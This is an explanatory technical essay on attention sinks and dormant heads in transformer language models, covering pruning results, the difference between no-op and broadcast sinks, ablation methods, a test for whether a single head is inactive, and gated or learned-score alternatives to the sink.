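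In Qwen3 4B, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma 3 4B lost 0.3 points on MMLU and about 13 points on GSM8K. These heads would have looked redundant if only MMLU had been tested.

The lost accuracy doesn't prove that some of these heads specialize in arithmetic. An MMLU question requires one choice, while a math problem requires a long chain of generated tokens, in which one mistake can ruin the solution. If pruning added a 1% chance of such a mistake at each token, only 37% of the originally correct solutions would still be correct after 100 tokens, which is the same share of its original accuracy that Qwen3 4B kept.

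Disabling heads seems to do less damage when they are chosen separately for each problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the fixed set of 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 49.1% to 44.5%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2025) chose heads for each problem and could zero 16.8% of them using the first-token weight, or 26.8% using the relative output norm, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The studies differ in other ways, but one would expect this result if many heads are dormant on some inputs and active on others.

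Removing many heads together also reduces accuracy more than tests of individual heads suggest, as in the pruning studies of 2019. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's heads, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.3% to 52.4%.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues call a sink with a long value vector a broadcast sink, because a head that attends to it sends the same vector to many tokens. They trained small models on two tasks, one that requires a no-op and one that requires a broadcast.

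In the no-op task described earlier, a head must reproduce some tokens and output zero for others. A closer test used a variant with 32 tokens per sequence, in which the model had to leave some tokens unchanged and erase the rest. The head should therefore add nothing to the tokens that stay unchanged. At those tokens, it gave 99.3% of its attention to the first token, compared with only 1.2% at tokens it should erase. The first token's value vector had a norm of 0.063, while the others averaged 7.87.

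They then changed either the sink's value vector or the attention to it:

| Change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | 0.019 |
| Replace it with an ordinary token's value vector | 0.500 |
| Block attention to the sink | 0.144 |

The third row shows that the head's attention to the sink can have a large effect. This attention normally has almost no effect because the sink's value vector is close to zero.

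In the broadcast task, the model has to add information from one token to every token in the sequence. If $x_i$ is the input at token $i$, the correct output is

$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation and $j^*$ is the token whose vector extends furthest in a fixed direction. This source token is in a different place in each sequence. The trained model attended to it strongly from everywhere, as it would to a sink, but the source's value vector was about as long as the others, with a norm of around 5.5.

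### Value norms and rank

One way to tell whether a head is inactive is to compare the norm of the sink's value vector with the norms of the head's other value vectors. The ratio is close to zero for a no-op and close to one for a broadcast.

The other measures how similar the head's outputs are across tokens. Let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that a head adds at each token, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Its stable rank is

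$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

This measure is 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector, and larger if the rows point in many directions. In the small broadcast model, it was about 1 in the layer that did the broadcasting.

The stable rank is informative only together with the value norm, because a dormant head may add the same tiny vector at every token, which also gives a stable rank near 1. A stable rank near 1 and a large norm for the sink's value vector together indicate a broadcast.

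For strong sinks, the two norms constrain each other through the bound that Fesser and colleagues proved. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 95% of its attention, its output has a norm of at most 0.1, and no other value vector has a norm above 5. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{0.1 + 0.05 \times 5}{0.95} \approx 0.37$$

If the sink's value vector in such a head instead had a norm of 2, the output would have a norm of at least 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.65, so the head couldn't be performing a no-op.

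The bound is too loose to be useful for weaker sinks. At 60% attention, the sink's value vector can have a norm of up to 3.5 under the bound. A short sink value doesn't guarantee a small output either. Even if $v_s$ is zero and the sink receives 95% of the attention, the remaining 5% can produce an output with a norm of up to 0.25. Measuring the output directly is therefore safer.

### Evidence from vision transformers

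Fesser and colleagues' evidence from large pretrained models comes entirely from vision transformers. They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2 Giant, an image model from Meta. Sinks in early and middle layers tended to have value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Many sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1.

As described earlier, setting the no-op group's value vectors to zero made little difference to the model's final representations. Replacing them with the head's average sink value or the sink value from another image also made little difference.

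For the broadcast group, setting the value to zero caused a large change, while replacing it with the head's average sink value or the value from another image caused a much smaller one. The model evidently depends on the vector that these heads add, but that vector is nearly the same for every image. So "broadcast" may be a misleading name for much of this behavior, because most of the shared vector seems to contain no information about the particular image.

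The number of sinks also depends heavily on the definition. In another vision transformer, which the researchers trained themselves, they counted 0.25 no-op sinks per image when the definition required 90% of tokens to give the sink at least half their attention, but only 0.02 when it required every token to do so.

It is unclear how common broadcast sinks are in language models. The first token's value vector is usually in or near the no-op range, and that token could broadcast only a constant. Later sinks, such as punctuation, have no such restriction.

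The closest evidence from a language model comes from Qwen2.5-Omni. Its sinks have short value vectors too, but Yoo and colleagues argue that the model uses these vectors as a shared bias. When they rotated the outputs of heads at other tokens toward the sink's value vector, accuracy on three tests of audio and video understanding rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Gains this small are weak evidence, and they show that moving outputs further in this direction can help, not that the model normally depends on it.

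### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The results for broadcast sinks depended on what replaced the original vector. Ablating a whole head also requires choosing what replaces its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe three common options: zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

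Each ablation method can harm a model's performance in two ways. It can delete information that later layers need, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". For example, later layers may process the input as if it were a different text, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

To estimate the size of the second effect, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. So most of the damage from the three usual methods didn't come from losing information.

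*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is generally no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. Dormant heads are a partial exception because their output is normally close to zero.

A simple example shows how the methods differ for such a head. Suppose it is dormant at 90% of tokens, where it always adds the same vector of norm 0.1. At the other 10%, it adds another fixed vector of norm 5, at right angles to the first. Each method changes the head's output by a vector of the following norm:

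| Replacement | Change at a dormant token | Change at an active token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Output from a random token elsewhere | 0 in 90% of cases, 5.0 in 10% | 5.0 in 90% of cases, 0 in 10% |
| Average over dormant tokens only | 0 | 5.0 |

When a head is dormant throughout a text, resample ablation sometimes replaces its output with an active one from another text. The model's predictions may then get worse even though the head was doing nothing. Mean ablation has a milder form of the same problem.

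Zero ablation avoids this problem but removes the small constant vector. If the model relies on that constant, zero ablation makes the head look important even when it supplies no information about the text. The last option in the table keeps the constant and removes only what the head adds when active. If zero ablation harms performance and this replacement doesn't, the model needs only the constant from this head. The broadcast sinks in vision transformers show much the same pattern.

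Zero ablation can be very misleading, as in the small broadcast model, where both attention layers attended strongly to the source token. Setting the source's value vector to zero in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, while doing so in the second raised it to 3.07, which made the first layer seem more important. Fesser and colleagues then replaced the vector with the source's value from another sequence. Replacing it in the second layer made the model broadcast the other sequence's information almost correctly, but replacing it in the first changed very little. The first layer's vector was therefore necessary for the computation but carried almost none of the information that the model broadcasts.

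Zero ablation tends to exaggerate a head's importance, so the result is more informative when ablation does no harm than when it does. A harmless ablation is fairly good evidence that the model could do without the head on that text, though another head may have performed the same function.

### A test for a single head

These results suggest testing a head in the following order. The first three steps only require running the model normally, so they take much less compute than ablation.

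1. **Attention weights.** Record the weight on the first token separately at each position, not just its average. Check for other sinks too, such as the second token, the first period and line breaks.
2. **Value norms.** Compare the sink's value vector with the head's other value vectors. A ratio below about 0.2 is consistent with a no-op. A ratio near one means that the head is adding something substantial, even if it attends to nothing except the sink.
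3. **Output norm.** Measure the head's whole output at each token and compare it with the outputs of other heads in the same layer. This accounts for the weights and values together, including any cancellation between them. It is best to measure the output after the last matrix multiplication, since that is what enters the residual stream.
4. **Ablation.** Set the output to zero and measure the change in prediction error at each token. If the error rises, repeat the test with the head's average dormant output. If it doesn't rise, ablate the head together with others that have similar attention patterns, in case one of them can take over its work.
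5. **Other texts.** Repeat all of this on different kinds of text, such as prose, code, math, dialogue and passages with repeated phrases, and on both short and long inputs.

The steps can give different results. A head may attend almost entirely to a sink but fail the second step because the sink's value vector is long. A head with a small output may still fail the fourth step because later layers are sensitive to that output. A head with a large output is active by the definition used here, even if ablating it has no effect on the text being tested.

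### Texts on which the head is active

Even a perfect null result in the fourth step applies only to the texts tested. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B would have given a null result on Wikipedia articles, but Guo and colleagues showed that the model needs that head on code.

More texts of the same kind would not have helped. Even with a random mixture of texts, a rare trigger is easy to miss. If a head is active in 1% of texts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. It takes about 300 texts to reduce that chance to 5%.

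Averaging the error over tokens can hide a head's effect even when the sample includes text that activates it. Suppose a head is active at one token in 1,000, and removing it raises the prediction error there by 2. The average error then rises by only 0.002, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The tokens where the error rises most are more informative than the average.

A more efficient approach is to search for exceptions using the head's output norm, which takes little compute to measure. One can record the norm at every token in a large and varied collection of texts, then ablate the head where the norm was largest. If even these ablations do not hurt the model's performance, they are much stronger evidence that the head is inactive than the same number of ablations on random texts.

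## What happens when a head is given another way to do nothing?

If attending to the first token is only a way for a head to switch off, a model with a separate off switch shouldn't need a sink. Developers have built several such switches, mostly to make models easier to train or compress, and each one is also a test of the no-op account.

Small models with ReLU or sigmoid attention did not form sinks, but they drop softmax, so their heads may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. The designs below keep softmax and add a constant to its denominator, add a learned score for each head, or gate the head's output.

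### A constant in the denominator

Evan Miller proposed the smallest change in a 2023 blog post, which was to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The 1 in the denominator acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, so the weights on the real tokens now add up to less than one. In the four-token example, scores of 0, −6, −6 and −6 gave the first token a weight of 0.993. With the new denominator, three ordinary tokens with scores of −6 get about 0.0025 each, and the remaining 0.993 goes to no token.

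In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained two GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in this term. The first token received 46% of all attention in the standard model and 4% in the modified one. Perplexity was 22.9 in the standard model and 22.7 in the modified one, so losing the sink did not worsen the model's predictions.

The massive activations were more persistent. At the first token, the largest activation, averaged over the layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134. At other tokens it hardly changed, from 1,015 to 967. Kaul and colleagues attribute the remaining large activations to the optimizer, much as Guo and colleagues did when they compared Adam with SGD. They wrote a version of Adam that keeps its running averages in a rotated coordinate system, so that it doesn't favor individual coordinates of the residual stream. Together,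 the two changes reduced the first token's largest activation to 318. The new optimizer alone left most of the sink in place.

The two changes also made models much easier to compress. Storing the weights of a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters in 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578. With both changes, perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

Sun and colleagues had also tried Miller's softmax in GPT-2, and it didn't eliminate massive activations there either. What did eliminate them was an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$ that each head learns in training:

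$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Most of the attention then went to the extra key-value pair. Two other variants failed to remove the massive activations. One gave heads a way to turn off but included no value vector, and the other added a learned vector to the attention output at full strength everywhere. The successful design adds a constant vector in proportion to the attention weight on the sink, as an ordinary sink with a short value vector does.

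Su and colleagues take this experiment as confirmation that a sink is an implicit bias, but results from GPT-2 alone are limited evidence for that conclusion. *Softpick* (2025), which proposes another replacement for softmax, also cites later work that found learned keys and values did not reliably counter massive activations.

### A learned score for each head

In 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models with a built-in alternative to the sink. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax. If $b_h$ is the learned score of head $h$, the weights are

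$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

With $b_h = 0$, this is Miller's formula. Training can raise $b_h$ to make a head dormant by default or lower it to keep the head active. OpenAI says the purpose is to let a head "pay no attention to any tokens", but reports no comparison with a model without the extra score.

The score is probably most useful in every second layer of these models, where each token can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. After the first 128 tokens of a text, heads in those layers can't attend to the first token.

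*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* provides the missing comparison at a smaller scale. It trains models from scratch with standard attention, with a learned sink score, and with a gate on each head's output. These are their average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Parameters | Standard | Learned sink score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
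| 2 billion | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

Both alternatives score higher than the standard model at every size, but by less than one point. Their error on held-out text is within 0.5% of the standard model's, and the smallest gated model's is slightly higher. It would be safer to say that the off switches don't harm the model than that they improve it.

### Heads that keep using the first token

The simple prediction is that the first-token sink should disappear from models with a learned sink score. In larger models it often doesn't.

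Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss, particularly in the middle layers. The sinks were strong in some layers and weak in the next, which the researchers attribute to the model alternating between full attention and a 128-token window.

The Chinese company MiniMax tested the same kind of score in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, report that the score became the sink in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity on agent tasks did not consistently improve, so MiniMax left the score out of its final design. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes the same problem in DeepSeek-V4, where the first token can still receive a substantial share of the spare attention despite the learned score.

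The first-token sink persists even in MiniMax's final design. To save computation, a small selector network picks only 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each token to attend to. Lai and colleagues found that the selector learned to give the first block a high probability in all layers and heads, although no rule requires it to include that block.

Sinks that survive alongside a learned score have at least three possible explanations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the model still uses the constant vector that a sink supplies. The score in gpt-oss has no value vector, so the model may have to get its constant from the first token. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiments, in which only the extra pair with a value vector eliminated massive activations.

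Another possibility is that the learned score is too rigid because it is the same at every token. The first token's score depends on the query, so an earlier layer can switch a head off by raising that score. With a fixed score, the earlier layer would have to lower the scores of all the other tokens instead.

One possible explanation is that both sinks work equally well and each head uses whichever one it happens to learn first. This partly fits MiniMax's pilot model, where the first token tended to remain a sink in the heads that gave the learned score little attention. If the two sinks are interchangeable, the surviving first-token sinks are not evidence against the no-op account.

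Miller's constant has no value vector and doesn't depend on the query, yet it removed nearly all of the sink in Kaul and colleagues' models. That counts against the first two explanations, at least for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Testing a learned score with and without its own value vector in a model the size of gpt-oss would help decide between them.

### A gate on the head's output

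A more direct off switch multiplies the head's output by a number between zero and one. Bondarenko and colleagues had already tried this in BERT and vision transformers. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested it at a much larger scale. In its simplest form, the output of head $h$ at token $i$ becomes

$$o_i' = \sigma(w_h \cdot x_i)\, o_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $x_i$ is the normalized residual stream at that token and $w_h$ is a learned vector. The head can still attend wherever it likes, but if the gate is near zero, it adds nothing.

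They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active at each token, on 400 billion tokens. The variants differ in what the gate can depend on and how far it can close. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers:

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
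| One for each coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

These variants are the best evidence for the no-op account in this group of experiments. The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can switch off a single head at a single token. A shared gate can't turn off one head and leave the others on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token receiving attention, so it can't adjust to whether the head's output is useful at the attending token. A gate that is the same for every input can't switch a head on and off. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 never turns the head off completely, and the sink is almost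 as strong as in the standard model.

The table again shows that sinks can persist when massive activations shrink. Gating the value vectors cuts the largest activation by 88%, but the first token still gets almost 30% of the attention.

At least part of the improvement in prediction seems to come from something other than removing the attention sink. The gate that never falls below 0.5 provides almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity while leaving the sink in place, and the shared gate provides 85% of it. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to added nonlinearity. A head's value and output matrices are two consecutive linear steps, so together they form a single, fairly limited linear map. Anything nonlinear between them makes the head more expressive. Just normalizing each head's output at that point lowered perplexity to 5.847.

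The stronger case against sinks comes from long texts. Qiu and colleagues took a standard and a gated model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and extended both to 32,000 tokens with further training. At that length, the standard model scored 79.5 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, and the gated model scored 79.8. The researchers then stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, without more training. At 128,000 tokens, the standard model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. After the stretching, the standard model's score at 32,000 tokens also fell from 79.5 to 37.9.

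Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sink depends on the original position encoding and can't adapt when the encoding changes. They didn't test this directly. Scores were equal before the change, which suggests that a sink does little harm at lengths the model has trained on.

### A gate that stayed open

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, set out to extend these measurements to Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token context. K3 replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size memory in 69 of its 93 layers and uses gated attention in the other 24. Rizwan and colleagues published their thresholds in advance. They count the sink as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length.

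However, they have not yet run that test. So far they have measured four models with about one million parameters each, trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768. The task was to find a value hidden in filler text. Two of the models imitated K3's mix of layers, but neither learned the task.

In the other two, attention to the first token was 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one. The ungated figure is the average of three runs that gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so the drop is weak evidence that the gate lowered attention. But the gate roughly halved the largest activations, from 74.9 to 36.2.

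The sink survived because the gate hadn't learned to close after only 1,500 training steps. Its average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the best model of Qiu and colleagues, so the heads had no effective way to turn off their output. This matches the result for the gate that couldn't fall below 0.5, but it provides very little evidence about gating in large models.

Changing the training objective had a clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model only on the final answer rather than on every position, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, and accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. But the sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues were trained with the usual objective and formed no sinks, so a sink seems to require both training on predictions at every position and attention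 weights that must sum to one.

### Sinks as implicit gates

If a gate can replace a sink, perhaps the sink was already a gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* makes this argument precise. It rewrites $1 - \alpha_{i1}$, the factor by which a sink with no value vector scales a head's output, as

$$1 - \alpha_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big)$$

Qiu and colleagues use the same sigmoid function for their gate. In the four-token example, the logarithm is about −4.9 and the first token's score is 0, so the gate is σ(−4.9), or about 0.007. For a head with a learned sink score, the sum covers all the real tokens and $b_h$ replaces $s_{i1}$.

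For a sink to act purely as a gate, its value vector must be zero. The paper reports that setting this vector to zero barely harms models. That is consistent with Cunningham and Muça Cirone's result in Llama 3.1 8B only if the harm they found was small.

The paper then compares an attention layer to a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. In this comparison, the heads are the experts and the sink is the router. But a router saves computation by skipping the experts it doesn't choose (the larger gpt-oss model uses 4 of 128 for each token), while a sink only scales down a head's output after the model has computed it.

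The comparison gives a useful way to measure how much the model uses each head, whichever kind of gate it has: average the head's gate over many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and the gated model Qwen3-Next 80B, some heads had high averages and many had low ones, which the paper reports as "head collapse". The imbalance grew during training in all three designs. It appeared earliest with explicit gates, perhaps because a standard model has to shrink the first token's value vector before its sink can work as a gate.

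These averages can hide heads that are active on only some texts. The paper acknowledges that the averages also miss sinks on other tokens, such as punctuation, and any first-token sink that remains alongside a learned score or a gate.

The paper adds a penalty for differences between the average gates of heads in the same layer, to spread the work more evenly. This raised the average benchmark score in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points. Some of the idleness in ordinary models may therefore be wasted capacity. But the penalty applies only to averages, so any head can still switch off at particular tokens, as long as the heads in a layer do so about equally often.

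### Resting without a sink

In the best gated model of Qiu and colleagues, the gate averaged 0.116, and most values were close to zero. A low average alone would prove little, since the head's output matrix could grow to compensate. But when the gate had to be the same for every input, it averaged 0.335. Much of the closing therefore depends on the input, as expected of a head that switches between dormant and active.

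So the heads in this model still seem to do little at many tokens, but without attending to the first token. Good models without first-token sinks show that the pattern can be replaced. But all of these models give heads another way to switch off, which leaves open whether heads need one.

To show that, researchers would need a model that predicts text well even though none of its heads can go silent, whether through a sink, a gate or value vectors that cancel out. The model whose gate never fell below 0.5 doesn't qualify, because its heads still used the first token.
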